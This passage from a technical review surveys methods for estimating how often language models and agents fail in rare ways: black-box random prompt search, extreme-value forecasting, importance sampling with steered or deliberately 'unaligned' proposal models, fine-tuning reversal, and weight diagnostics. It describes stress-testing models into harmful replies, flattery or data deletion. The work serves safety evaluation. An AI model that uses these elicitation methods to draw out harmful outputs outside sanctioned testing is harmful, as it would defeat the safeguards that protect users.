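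The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N random samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%. Naive Monte Carlo would need about 1,100N samples to get a standard error that small.

The method doesn't yet work on trained networks. Training can create specific, complicated dependencies between activations, which the algorithm would ignore even when they matter most. The Center hopes to give the algorithm extra information about which dependencies to track, updated at each step of training. This looks difficult even for networks much smaller than the models in Wu and Hilton's experiment, which have millions of parameters. The Center says matching random sampling on one 432-parameter model in *AlgZoo*, a collection of small models for this kind of research, would be a major breakthrough.

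### Testing a model without seeing inside it

All of the methods so far need access to the model's scores, gradients, activations or weights, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. Their method, RareTrap, uses splitting, and it gets around the difficulty of making small changes to text by generating each prompt from a list of numbers:

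1. Draw 200 numbers, each from a standard bell curve.
2. For each of 40 positions in the prompt, transform the numbers in a fixed way to get a point in the embedding space of a small open model. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent a model's tokens.
3. Choose the token nearest to each point, and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the tested model and score the reply.

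A small change to the 200 numbers usually changes only some of the tokens, so splitting can move gradually towards worse replies. The tester doesn't need to calculate p(x), because the numbers have a known distribution and determine the prompt. Each level has 1,000 tests, of which the tester keeps the worst 10% and makes 900 new calls to generate the next level.

Eshra and colleagues measured how often a reply reached 20,000 tokens and how often it became almost entirely repetitive. Both failures waste computing time. The table shows their estimates for the first failure, using embeddings from either the tested model or Qwen3-0.6B, a small model made by Alibaba.

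| Tested model | Own embeddings | Qwen3-0.6B embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the embeddings changes the prompts, and it changes Nemotron's estimated failure rate by a factor of almost 60. It can also change which model fails more often. GPT-OSS's estimated failure rate is 16 times Mistral's in the first column and a fifth of Mistral's in the second. Using a simpler formula in step 2, with Nemotron's own embeddings and the same random numbers, reduced the median reply from over 20,000 tokens to 592.

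These prompts are strings of tokens that nobody chose for their meaning, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues say so and describe their estimates as reference measurements for comparing models. That comparison is fair only in the second column, where every model gets the same prompts, and even there a different set of embeddings might reverse the result.

They also tested two commercial models from early 2026, using the Qwen3-0.6B embeddings. The estimated rate of replies reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 ran at the "xhigh" setting and Claude at "high", so the difference may partly reflect how much reasoning each setting allows. Anthropic's safety filter also blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude, and a blocked prompt can't produce a long reply.

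Eshra and colleagues compared the method with naive Monte Carlo (random testing), using two models for each kind of failure and running the method five times in each case. In all four cases, the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from random testing. They claim accuracy only for the range of failure rates they checked.

Most of the failures weren't very rare. In 16 of the 40 evaluations of open models, at least 10% of the first 200 prompts failed, so splitting wasn't necessary. Only 2 of the 40 estimates were below 1 in 1,000. For the lowest, 4.1 in 10,000, splitting took 3,700 calls. If the copies were fully independent, that estimate's relative error would be about 17%, and naive Monte Carlo would need about 86,000 calls to match it. Real copies aren't independent, so the actual saving is smaller. These experiments don't show whether the method works for much rarer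 failures.

### Extrapolating from a moderate sample

RareTrap can calculate probabilities because it generates its own prompts. A company that wants to know how often its model fails on real requests may have only a sample of them, with no formula for p(x) and no way to generate realistic new ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from such a sample to the much larger number of prompts a deployed model receives.

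The method starts with the failure probability of each sampled prompt, mu(x), taken over the model's random choice of words. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how high mu(x) will get among many more prompts. For each level u, the tester finds the share of prompts with mu(x) above u. At high u, the logarithm of this share tends to form a straight line when plotted against −log(−log u). The tester fits this line to the worst prompts in the sample and extends it to higher values of u.

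Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and the fitted line gives 1 prompt in 100 a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this plot means that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts:

| Share of prompts | Failure probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
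| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Sample |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Sample |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

The worst prompt in the test fails about once in 10,000 replies, but among a million prompts the tester should expect one that fails about once in 15. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts could predict failures like help with dangerous chemical synthesis for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

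The forecast is mainly about the worst prompts, but the tester can also use the line to estimate the overall failure rate, mu, by averaging mu(x) over all prompts. If the line in the example held even for the very worst prompts, mu would be about 1.3 in a million. However, over 90% of that would come from prompts worse than the 1-in-1,000 level, where the sample contains almost no data, so a small error in the slope could greatly change the estimate.

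A straight line also can't predict a separate kind of failure that is absent from the sample. If one prompt in 100,000 includes a cue that always triggers the failure, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it. That cue alone would add 1 in 100,000 to mu, more than seven times the forecast. The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, whereas with importance sampling a tester can reweight old results when the distribution changes in a known way.

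The tester also has to measure mu(x) for each prompt before fitting the line. This is easy when the failure is one exact string, because mu(x) is the product of the probabilities the model gives to the string's tokens. For a broader failure, such as any harmful answer, measuring a rate of one in a million with a 10% relative error would take 100 million replies to a single prompt. Parulekar and Liu suggest using rare-event methods to supply these probabilities, so the tester then has to estimate how often a fixed prompt produces a rare output.

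## Language models: rare outputs when the prompt is fixed

When the tester estimates mu(x) for a single prompt, the only randomness comes from the tokens the model samples. Weighted ensemble sampling handles this case by copying half-finished answers. Most methods in this section instead use a proposal distribution from a second model that fails more often on the same prompt.

### A second model as the proposal

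If the second model writes an answer y, the importance weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens:

w(y) = Π p(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens) / q(y_t | prompt and earlier tokens)

where p is the target model's probability for each token and q is the second model's. To get p, the tester runs the target model once over the finished answer and reads off the probability it gave to each token. The probabilities have to reflect the sampling settings that users get. If the real product never picks very unlikely tokens, an answer containing one has a weight of zero.

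Suppose a failure takes two unlikely tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 in the target model, so that mu(x) is 1 in a million. The second model gives each token a probability of 1 in 10, so it fails about once in 100 answers. Each failure has a weight of (0.001/0.1)², or 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 answers, the tester sees about 100 failures, which gives an estimate of about 1 in a million with a relative error of about 10%. Naive Monte Carlo would need 100 million answers for the same precision.

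Like any proposal, the second model should make every form of the failure more common by the same factor. A model altered to misbehave may instead make one blunt wording much more common and leave the others as rare as before. A general change in writing style also makes the weights uneven, even if it is unrelated to the failure.

### Steering the model's activations

Angell and colleagues shift the target model's activations while it writes. They find the direction of the shift by comparing average activations on contrasting sets of examples, such as flattering and balanced replies. A stronger shift produces more failures but makes the weights more uneven. To bring the proposal back towards the target, they can mix the steered and target models' probabilities at every token, or let the steered model write only the first few tokens and then switch to the target model. After the switch, every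 token's ratio is 1, so the weight stops changing.

Mixing at every token protects the estimate less than a defensive mixture. If half of each token's probability comes from the target model, no token's ratio exceeds 2, but the ratios multiply, so the weight of a 50-token answer could in principle reach 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. A defensive mixture that draws half of the whole answers from the target model would limit every weight to 2.

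Angell and colleagues choose the settings by adapting the cross-entropy method. They generate a pilot sample with random settings for each answer and have a judge label it. They then pick the settings that give the harmful answers the highest average log-probability, after weighting those answers to match their frequency in the target model. Testing another combination of settings takes one run over each existing answer, without generating new answers. They used 10% of the requests for the pilot and kept the same settings for all of them, so the compute needed for the search doesn't grow with the number of prompts.

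They tested five models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 313 harmful requests. They report using 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the rates measured from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, and estimating rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The reference rates are too imprecise to check the second claim closely. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reference sample contains one harmful answer on average, so the relative error of the measured rate is about 100%. Even with ten harmful answers, a rate of 1 in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

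The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference sample had no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence of the method's accuracy for rates below 1 in 10,000. One published estimate is 5 in a trillion, which is too low for anyone to confirm by counting harmful answers in a sample.

Angell and colleagues also measured how often two of the models flattered the user or invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer. But when Liu and colleagues applied the same method to toxic children's stories, which occurred at a rate of about 1 in 100,000, it was less precise than naive Monte Carlo. A tester can't assume that a steered model will produce different kinds of failure in the same proportions as the unsteered model.

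### Training a proposal without examples of failure

The pilot for a steered proposal has to contain some failures, but when the failure rate is one in a billion, even a steered model may not produce any. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a method that can start without any failures. The researchers, at Columbia Business School, use gradients to adjust the weights of a copy of the target model so that the copy fails more often.

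Training needs something to improve before the first failure appears. They use a search signal, a quantity computed from the copy's token probabilities that tends to rise with the chance of failure. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw 128 answers from the current copy.
2. Calculate the search signal for each answer, along with a penalty for how far the copy's next-token probabilities have moved from the target model's.
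3. Adjust the copy to increase the signal minus λ times the penalty.
4. Raise λ if the importance weights have become too uneven, and lower it if they are more even than necessary.
5. After 300 rounds, draw fresh answers from the final copy and calculate the importance-sampling estimate from those.

The signal can be broader than the failure itself. For example, if the failure is that an AI agent gains elevated permissions and deletes important data, it requires a delete command, so the signal could be the probability of issuing one. Some of the resulting runs will contain a delete command without the elevated permissions, and the tester counts these as passes. A signal that is too narrow is riskier than one that is too broad, because training then misses some ways of failing and the penalty can't correct for this.

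The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy from the target model, summed over the answer. The variance depends instead on the chi-squared divergence among failures, but the researchers found that too hard to measure during training. Most of the chi-squared divergence comes from failures that the copy under-samples, which rarely appear in a batch, so the measured value is most misleading when the copy's coverage of failures is worst.

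They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, and on Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most of these tests, the "failure" is that a chosen token appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. A tester can estimate the probability of such an event without counting occurrences. Along any ordinary text, the tester adds up the probabilities the model gave to the chosen token at each position until it first appears. The average of this sum over many texts is exactly mu(x). Every text contributes to the estimate for every token in the vocabulary, and the reference values for the rarest tokens have relative errors of only about 1%. These references are much better than counts, but the same method makes importance sampling unnecessary for these events.

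The researchers mainly ask how many texts a method needs for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth. Naive Monte Carlo meets this standard once it has a 95% chance of sampling at least one failure, which takes about 3/mu texts, where mu is the failure rate. For tokens with rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, naive Monte Carlo needed about 92 million texts of 50 tokens, while Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 after training. With training included, the average gain was about 950-fold for 50-token texts and 1,750-fold for 10-token texts. It stayed above 800-fold when the researchers tightened the standard to about a factor of three.

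Training a proposal takes too much computation to be worthwhile for more common failures. The paper's figures imply that training one for 10-token texts on GPT-2 takes about as much computation as drawing 68,000 ordinary texts. By the factor-of-ten standard, naive Monte Carlo therefore takes less computation for any rate above roughly 1 in 23,000. A tester with 1,000 prompts would also have to train 1,000 proposals, unless a proposal trained on one prompt worked on others.

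The results were also weaker for a larger model and for more complicated events. With 10-token texts, Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 texts, compared with 350 for GPT-2. Among events that required three particular words in a fixed order, the rarest (about 1 in 800,000) took 1,152 texts. A similar event that allowed any order was three times as common but took 4,096 texts, because the proposal had to cover every ordering. Including training, the gain over naive Monte Carlo was 35-fold for the fixed-order event and 11-fold for the any-order event.

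### Extrapolating instead of reweighting

A proposal can only help with failures it produces. In extrapolation, the tester instead amplifies the failure to several degrees, measures the rate at each, and follows the trend back to the unaltered model. This assumes that the trend continues through the range where failures are too rare to measure.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, apply this idea to models that developers have fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. It builds on an earlier method called logit-path extrapolation, which fits a line to failure rates measured at several points between a model and a less safe version of it. ALE gets its path by reversing the change that fine-tuning made. At amplification level a, the probability of each next token is proportional to

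(base probability) × (base probability / fine-tuned probability)ᵃ

Setting a = 0 gives the base model, and a = −1 gives the fine-tuned one. Positive values move past the base model, away from the fine-tuned one.

Suppose the failure is a single token with a probability of 1% in the base model and 0.1% in the fine-tuned one. Amplification then gives these failure rates:

| Amplification level | −1 (fine-tuned) | 0 (base) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
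|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 1% | 9.2% | 51% | 91% |

At first, each step multiplies the rate by about ten, so the logarithm of the rate rises in a nearly straight line. The line flattens as the rate approaches 100%. A tester who extrapolates back from the flatter part will greatly overestimate the original rate.

In the first example from Reichherzer and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model, has to write code that compares two secret tokens. The fine-tuned version should use a comparison that always takes the same time. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can reveal part of the secret. The researchers measured the failure rate at four levels of amplification using 4,096 answers in total, about 1/87 of the number they needed to count failures directly. A straight line through the four points gave estimates within a factor of about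 2.5 of the directly counted rates for both the base and the fine-tuned model, though they say this was partly luck.

### Getting the slope from one batch

ALE needs only one level of amplification, because each failure contains information about the slope. The failure rate P is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers. When a changes slightly, the probability of each answer changes by that probability times the slope of its logarithm. Adding these changes up and dividing by P gives

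slope of log P = average, over failing answers, of the slope of log(probability of the answer)

The tester can calculate the right-hand side from the failures in one batch. For each token, let d be the logarithm of the ratio of its base probability to its fine-tuned probability. For each token in an answer, the tester subtracts from d the average d of all the tokens the amplified model could have chosen at that point. The slope for the answer is the sum of these differences.

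In the single-token example, a batch at a = 1 gives a failure rate of 9.2% and a slope of 2.10, so each step back divides the rate by e^2.10, or about 8.1. The resulting estimates are 1.1% for the base model and 0.14% for the fine-tuned one, close to the true rates of 1% and 0.1%. With a batch at a = 2, each step back divides the rate by only 3.1, and the estimate for the fine-tuned model is 1.7%, about 17 times too high.

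The tester therefore has to find the highest level before the bend, and ALE does this without labeling any answers. Reichherzer and colleagues generate 128 answers at each of 13 to 23 levels and measure how far the amplified model's probabilities have diverged from the base model's. If amplification changed only the share of answers that fail, this divergence would level off at the logarithm of 1/P(0), where P(0) is the base model's failure rate, and so would determine that rate exactly. In practice, amplification also changes which failures the model produces, so the divergence gives a poor estimate of the rate, but its shape shows roughly where the line begins to bend. In the secret-token example, this search gave the upper end of the range that they had earlier chosen by eye with labeled answers.

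They compared ALE with direct counts for 41 failure rates, using 1,024 labeled answers for each batch. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. With 1,024 ordinary answers instead, most rates in a similar set couldn't be estimated because no failures appeared. Using the slopes was also more accurate than fitting a line through several points with the same number of labels. The typical error was a factor of 1.35 for a single batch, compared with 2.1 when the labels were spread over four levels.

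ALE mainly reduces the number of labels needed. For short pieces of code, it used about 14,300 labeled answers, while importance sampling with a labeled pilot used 56,100. But ALE's search also used unlabeled answers, which brought its total to 50,200, only 11% fewer than the other method. Programs judged the code in these experiments, so labeling took little effort. The reduction in labels would matter more if people had to read the answers.

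The 41 rates also exclude cases with fewer than five failures in the direct count, because estimates for those cases could not be checked. In a separate run, a stricter version of the search gave no estimate for 7 of 23 cases. Of the 35 rates selected for checking, the stricter version estimated 30 to within a factor of three and gave no estimate for the other five.

### When failures take several forms

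Reichherzer and colleagues calculated one reweighted estimate from the same batches and another from batches at levels chosen with a labeled pilot. For the pilot, they used the selection rule from Angell and colleagues' method but not the steering, so they didn't test the whole method.

For short pieces of code, where failures took a single form, reweighting with the pilot was the most accurate method. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation. For whole functions, the best method depended on coverage, the share of directly counted failures whose code also appeared among the amplified failures. The table shows eight of the 12 results. The last three columns give the estimate divided by the direct count, so 1 is a perfect match.

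| Coverage | Failures per 100,000 | Extrapolation | Reweighting the same batch | Reweighting with a pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 61% | 110 | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 94% | 9 | 1.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 97% | 19 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 720 | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

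Extrapolation was closest in all five cases with coverage below 90%, and one of the reweighted estimates was closest in the other seven. The tester can't use this to choose a method, because calculating coverage requires the failures that are too rare to collect.

Estimates can be far off when a failure takes several forms. Suppose form A occurs once in a million answers and form B occurs ten times in a million. Each step of amplification makes A ten times as common and leaves B unchanged. After four steps, A occurs once in 100 answers and B still occurs once in 100,000. A batch of 1,000 answers will contain about ten examples of A and, 99% of the time, none of B. Reweighting those batches gives an estimate of about 1 in a million, when the true rate is 11 in a million. The other 1% of the time, the batch will usually contain one example of B. That example has a weight of 1 because amplification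 didn't change B's frequency, and it makes the estimate about 90 times too high.

Extrapolation doesn't solve this problem, because the slope comes almost entirely from form A. Following it back four steps also gives 1 in a million, so both estimates are 11 times too low. ALE reports the reweighted estimate as a cross-check, but its agreement with the extrapolated estimate is weak evidence that amplification has found every form of the failure.

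Extrapolation does better when the failing answers change gradually along the path while the total rate falls at a steady pace. The line can then be right even if the two ends of the path share no failing programs. Something like this may explain the estimate that was 1.31 times the direct count despite zero coverage, although one success doesn't show how often to expect such a result.

The rows with 10 and 8 failures per 100,000 have another explanation. They come from a task in which the program must load a file safely. Reichherzer and colleagues found that in every failure in those two direct counts, the program loaded the file safely but didn't handle an error that the test provoked. The test therefore flagged code that hadn't shown the security flaw it was meant to detect. Fine-tuning had made the real flaw so rare that the remaining failures were mostly false alarms, and reversing the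 fine-tuning didn't make false alarms much more common. A tester whose two estimates disagree should look at the failures themselves before deciding which number to believe.

Reweighting and extrapolation also work best at different levels of amplification. When the researchers moved the batch two levels higher, all 35 reweighted estimates were accurate to within a factor of three. Only six extrapolated estimates were that accurate when the batch was one level higher. At three levels higher, one reweighted estimate was 283 times too low. A single answer had supplied 99% of that estimate at two levels higher, and it didn't appear in the new batch.

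### Rewriting whole answers

Dorman and colleagues use the target model itself instead of building a second one. They cut a complete text at a random point, have the model write a new ending, and use the Metropolis–Hastings rule to decide whether to keep it. Repeating this produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each text depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain samples from their proposal, which multiplies each text's normal probability by a factor based on its score.

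Suppose the factor doubles for each extra grade of reading difficulty. If the model writes the endings and the texts all have the same length, the model's probabilities cancel out when the tester decides whether to accept a new text. The tester then always accepts a harder text, and accepts one that is a grade easier half the time. Dorman and colleagues run chains with several factors and combine them, solving for all the unknown totals at once. This extends bridge sampling from two distributions to many.

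They demonstrated the method on a small model that writes children's stories, using it to estimate how often a story is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability. They checked the estimates against ordinary random samples, so they couldn't verify the estimates for the rarest stories.

The Columbia researchers ran their own test of Markov-chain sampling on events with known probabilities. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that the sampling was accurate for moderately rare tokens but never produced one with a rate below about 1 in 100,000, even with 1.38 times the computation of a complete Iterative Unalignment estimate. The test isn't neutral, because the researchers were comparing a competing method with their own on events that suit theirs. But the result is plausible, because a chain that changes one ending at a time can take very long to find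 an isolated group of texts if nothing along the way has a higher score.

### What access each method needs

The table summarizes what a tester needs for each method. The last column gives the lowest rates for which there is a reference value to check estimates against. For steered proposals, that reference value is very rough.

| Method | What the tester supplies | Access to the target model | Main cost | Lowest rates checked |
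|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Contrasting examples, and a pilot that contains failures | Weights and activations | One pilot for all prompts, then 500 to 1,000 answers per prompt | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment | A search signal | Weights and gradients | 38,400 training texts for each event | 1 in a billion |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | A second version of the model, from before or during fine-tuning | All next-token probabilities, for both versions | About 1,700 to 2,900 unlabeled answers and 1,024 labeled ones per case | A few in 100,000 |
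| Markov-chain sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | A score that rises towards the failure | Ability to continue a text from any point | Many rewritten endings | About 1 in 100,000 |

A company can use any of these on its own models, and anyone can use them on models with published weights. Most outsiders testing a commercial model cannot use the first three. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for proposal distributions that need only the token probabilities and the ability to write the start of the model's answer.

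ALE also requires that fine-tuning changed how often the failure occurs. If developers never trained against a failure, reversing their training may not make it more common.

### From short answers to long agent runs

None of these experiments comes close to covering a long run by an AI agent, which may write tens of thousands of tokens while it works through a task. The texts in the Iterative Unalignment tests had at most 50 tokens, and the code in the ALE tests was rarely much longer than 100 tokens. Angell and colleagues tested single replies from models that answer without reasoning first.

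Only the tokens the agent wrote affect the weight, because the probabilities of the tools' responses cancel, as do those of a simulated user's messages. But the agent's tokens include all of its reasoning, even when the judge looks only at the final action. The variance of the weights tends to grow with each extra token. For GPT-2, the number of texts needed about tripled as their length increased from 10 to 50 tokens, which is far too short a range to predict what would happen at 10,000. Extrapolation avoids the weights, but its slope is also a sum over all the tokens and becomes noisier as answers get longer.

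A tester could limit the problem by skewing only a few important steps, as Feng and colleagues did at critical moments in traffic. For the agent that might delete data, the proposal could change the probability of issuing the command and sample everything else from the target model. This would miss any failure caused earlier in the run, for example by a mistaken plan that makes deleting the data look reasonable.

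## How a reweighted estimate goes wrong, and the signs

A reweighted estimate can be badly wrong while every figure reported with it looks good. Suppose that in the two-group example, ordinary inputs (99% of use) fail once in 10,000 instead of once in a million, while unusual inputs still fail once in 100. The true failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000199, or 1.99 in 10,000, and about half of all failures happen on ordinary inputs.

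A tester who doesn't know this runs 10,000 tests and puts 99.9% of them on unusual inputs. Each unusual input then has a weight of 0.01/0.999, or about 0.01, and each ordinary input has a weight of 0.99/0.001, or 990. The tester will see about 100 failures on unusual inputs, which together add 100 × 0.01/10,000, or 1 in 10,000, to the estimate. Only about ten tests use ordinary inputs, so the chance of seeing a failure among them is about 1 in 1,000. If one occurs, it adds 990/10,000, or 0.099, to the estimate. The apparent error in the table is the relative error the tester would calculate from the spread of the results.

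| Failures on ordinary inputs | Chance | Estimate | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 10% |
| One | 0.1% | 991 in 10,000 | 100% |

The estimate is unbiased, because 0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.0991 = 0.000199. But that average depends on the one run in 1,000 that gives an answer about 500 times too high. A tester who runs the evaluation once will almost certainly report half the true rate. Ten repeats are unlikely to reveal the error, because there is a 99% chance that all of them will give about 1 in 10,000. By the variance formula, the true relative error is about 1,600%, compared with 71% for 10,000 naive tests.

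### Effective sample size

The most common check on a set of weights is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of tests. If 99 tests have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99, it is 198²/9,900, so the 100 tests are equivalent to about four equally weighted ones.

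Only failures add to the plain estimate of a failure rate, so the tester calculates the effective sample size from the failures' weights. In the opening example, about 100 failures all have the same weight, so their effective sample size is also about 100, the maximum possible. As the number of tests grows, the ratio of effective to actual sample size approaches 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the divergence that measures weight dispersion in the variance decomposition. In this example, that limit is about 1 in 25,000.

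The effective sample size calculated from all 10,000 tests is very different. It is about ten, because the ten ordinary tests carry 99% of the total weight. Such a low value would be a useful warning here, but good proposals can produce one too. In the bell-curve example of a car that crashes when x is above 4, the final cross-entropy proposal is very efficient, yet 1,000 tests from it would typically have an effective sample size of only a handful. A poor proposal can also produce a high value. If the tester in the opening example runs only 1,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses an ordinary input, in which case all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 1,000.

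### How many tests a proposal needs

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a rule for how many tests a proposal needs. Let L be the average of log(p(x | failure)/q(x)) over failures as they occur in normal use, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the cross-entropy method minimizes. If the log ratios cluster around L, the estimate becomes accurate at roughly e^L tests and is unreliable with far fewer.

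Naive Monte Carlo uses p(x) itself as the proposal. Every failing input has p(x | failure) = p(x)/mu, so the ratio is always 1/mu and e^L = 1/mu. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the rule gives 100,000 tests, enough to expect one failure. The estimate starts to become useful around that scale, but a relative error of 10% takes 100 times as many tests.

For a language model, the ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so L is a sum over tokens. Suppose each token adds 0.05 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), so the ideal distribution typically gives each token of a failing answer about 5% more probability than the proposal does. For 200-token answers, L is 10 nats, and the estimate needs about e¹⁰, or 22,000, tests. Doubling the length to 400 tokens raises L to 20 nats and the requirement to about 485 million tests. To keep the requirement at 22,000 for the longer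 answers, the proposal would have to be twice as close to the ideal at every token.

The number of conditions in a simulator has the same effect. Shifting each of 404 irrelevant quantities by 0.1 standard deviations adds about 2 nats, which multiplies the number of tests by about 7.5. The variance formula gave a factor of 57 for the same shifts. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights strongly affect the variance but have less influence when the logarithms are averaged. It notes that e^L is never more than 1 + χ² and can be far smaller, so a typical run may be accurate with many fewer tests than the variance formula gives.

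The rule is misleading when the log ratios don't cluster. In the opening example, e^L is about 15,000, which suggests that 10,000 tests are nearly enough. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give an exact condition that avoids this problem. Draw a failure as it would occur in normal use, and calculate

(its importance weight) / (n × mu)

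A reweighted estimate becomes accurate if and only if almost every real failure, if it turned up in the tests, would add only a tiny fraction of the true rate to the estimate. In the opening example, half of all real failures have a weight of 990, and each would add about 500 times the true rate. Reducing that to a tenth of the true rate would take 50 million tests.

Beh and colleagues also prove that an estimate can be reliable only if the expected number of failures in the sample is large, and that it can be unreliable even then, as with the 100 failures in the opening example.

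A tester can't calculate L or check the exact condition without already knowing where the failures are. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this and look for a test that uses only the sample.

### Failures the proposal misses

The usual rule is to stop testing when the estimated variance is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a number of tests, bounded regardless of the target and proposal, at which the estimated variance will probably be below that tolerance. The number of tests needed for an accurate estimate has no such bound. Their bound for the stopping rule is too large to matter in practice (about 10³⁰³ tests for a tolerance of 0.1), but they also give a practical example.

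They drew samples of 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They then estimated the total probability, which is exactly 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for every sample size up to a million and was a misleading measure of the actual error. In 1,000 samples, the highest count is usually around 66 heads, but nearly 80% of the target distribution lies above 66, so the samples that would reveal the error are missing.

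As an alternative, they suggest computing the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaging that share over repeated samples, and requiring the average to be below, say, 1%. This worked for the coins, but they also give a case where it fails. Suppose the proposal draws one of N points with equal probability, and the target has about half its probability on one of them. Until the proposal draws that point, every weight is 1/2, so the check can pass even though the estimate of the target's total probability is 1/2 instead of 1.

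*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that the same thing happens with rare failures. In its example, x follows a bell curve, and the system fails when x is above a high threshold or below a low one. The tester centers the proposal on the high threshold. As the thresholds become more extreme, the true relative error grows exponentially. But unless the tester runs an enormous number of tests, the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, and the apparent error stays small.

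For example, with thresholds of 4 and −3, the true failure rate is 138 in 100,000, but the tester will report about 3.2 in 100,000, which is 44 times too low. A test drawn from the proposal falls below −3 about once in a trillion draws, so the results look exactly as they would if the lower region didn't exist.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* describes a toy experiment in which the proposal concentrated on one side of the failure region and under-sampled the other. The researchers drew many batches from this proposal and estimated χ² from each batch's weights. Most batches contained nothing from the under-sampled side, so most of the estimates were far below the true value. The paper concludes that a missed kind of failure can make χ² arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high. The paper's training method uses effective sample size only as rough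 feedback, with a target of 10% of the number of failures once failures are common.

The weights therefore can't reliably show that the sample missed a type of failure, so the evidence has to come from outside the sample. If red teaming or user reports have turned up other failures, the tester can calculate the weight each would have had under the proposal. If that weight would have changed the estimate substantially, the proposal covers that kind of failure badly. This check takes very little computation, but it applies only to failures that somebody has already found.

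The other remedy is to test the neglected inputs. In the opening example, ten ordinary tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate for ordinary inputs, so the tester has learned almost nothing about 99% of use. Showing that ordinary inputs add less than 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate would take about 30,000 ordinary tests without a failure. If ordinary inputs cause half the failures, very little skewing is worthwhile. The best split would put 91% of the tests on ordinary inputs and reach a 10% relative error with about 300,000 tests, compared with 502,000 for naive Monte Carlo.

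### Heavy-tailed weights

Sometimes the sample contains warning signs, such as a single test that accounts for most of the estimate. A few very large weights suggest there are larger ones the tester hasn't drawn yet.

The Pareto-tail diagnostic, developed by Aki Vehtari and colleagues, turns this into a number. The tester fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard formula for the tails of distributions, to the largest weights, usually no more than the top fifth. The shape parameter, k, is larger when the tail falls off more slowly. The distribution's variance is finite only if k is below 1/2, and its average only if k is below 1. Testers usually treat an estimate as unreliable if k is above about 0.7. For a failure rate, they should apply the diagnostic to the failed tests. A low k doesn't show that the estimate is sound. In the opening example, the failures all have the same weight,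 so there is no tail to fit.

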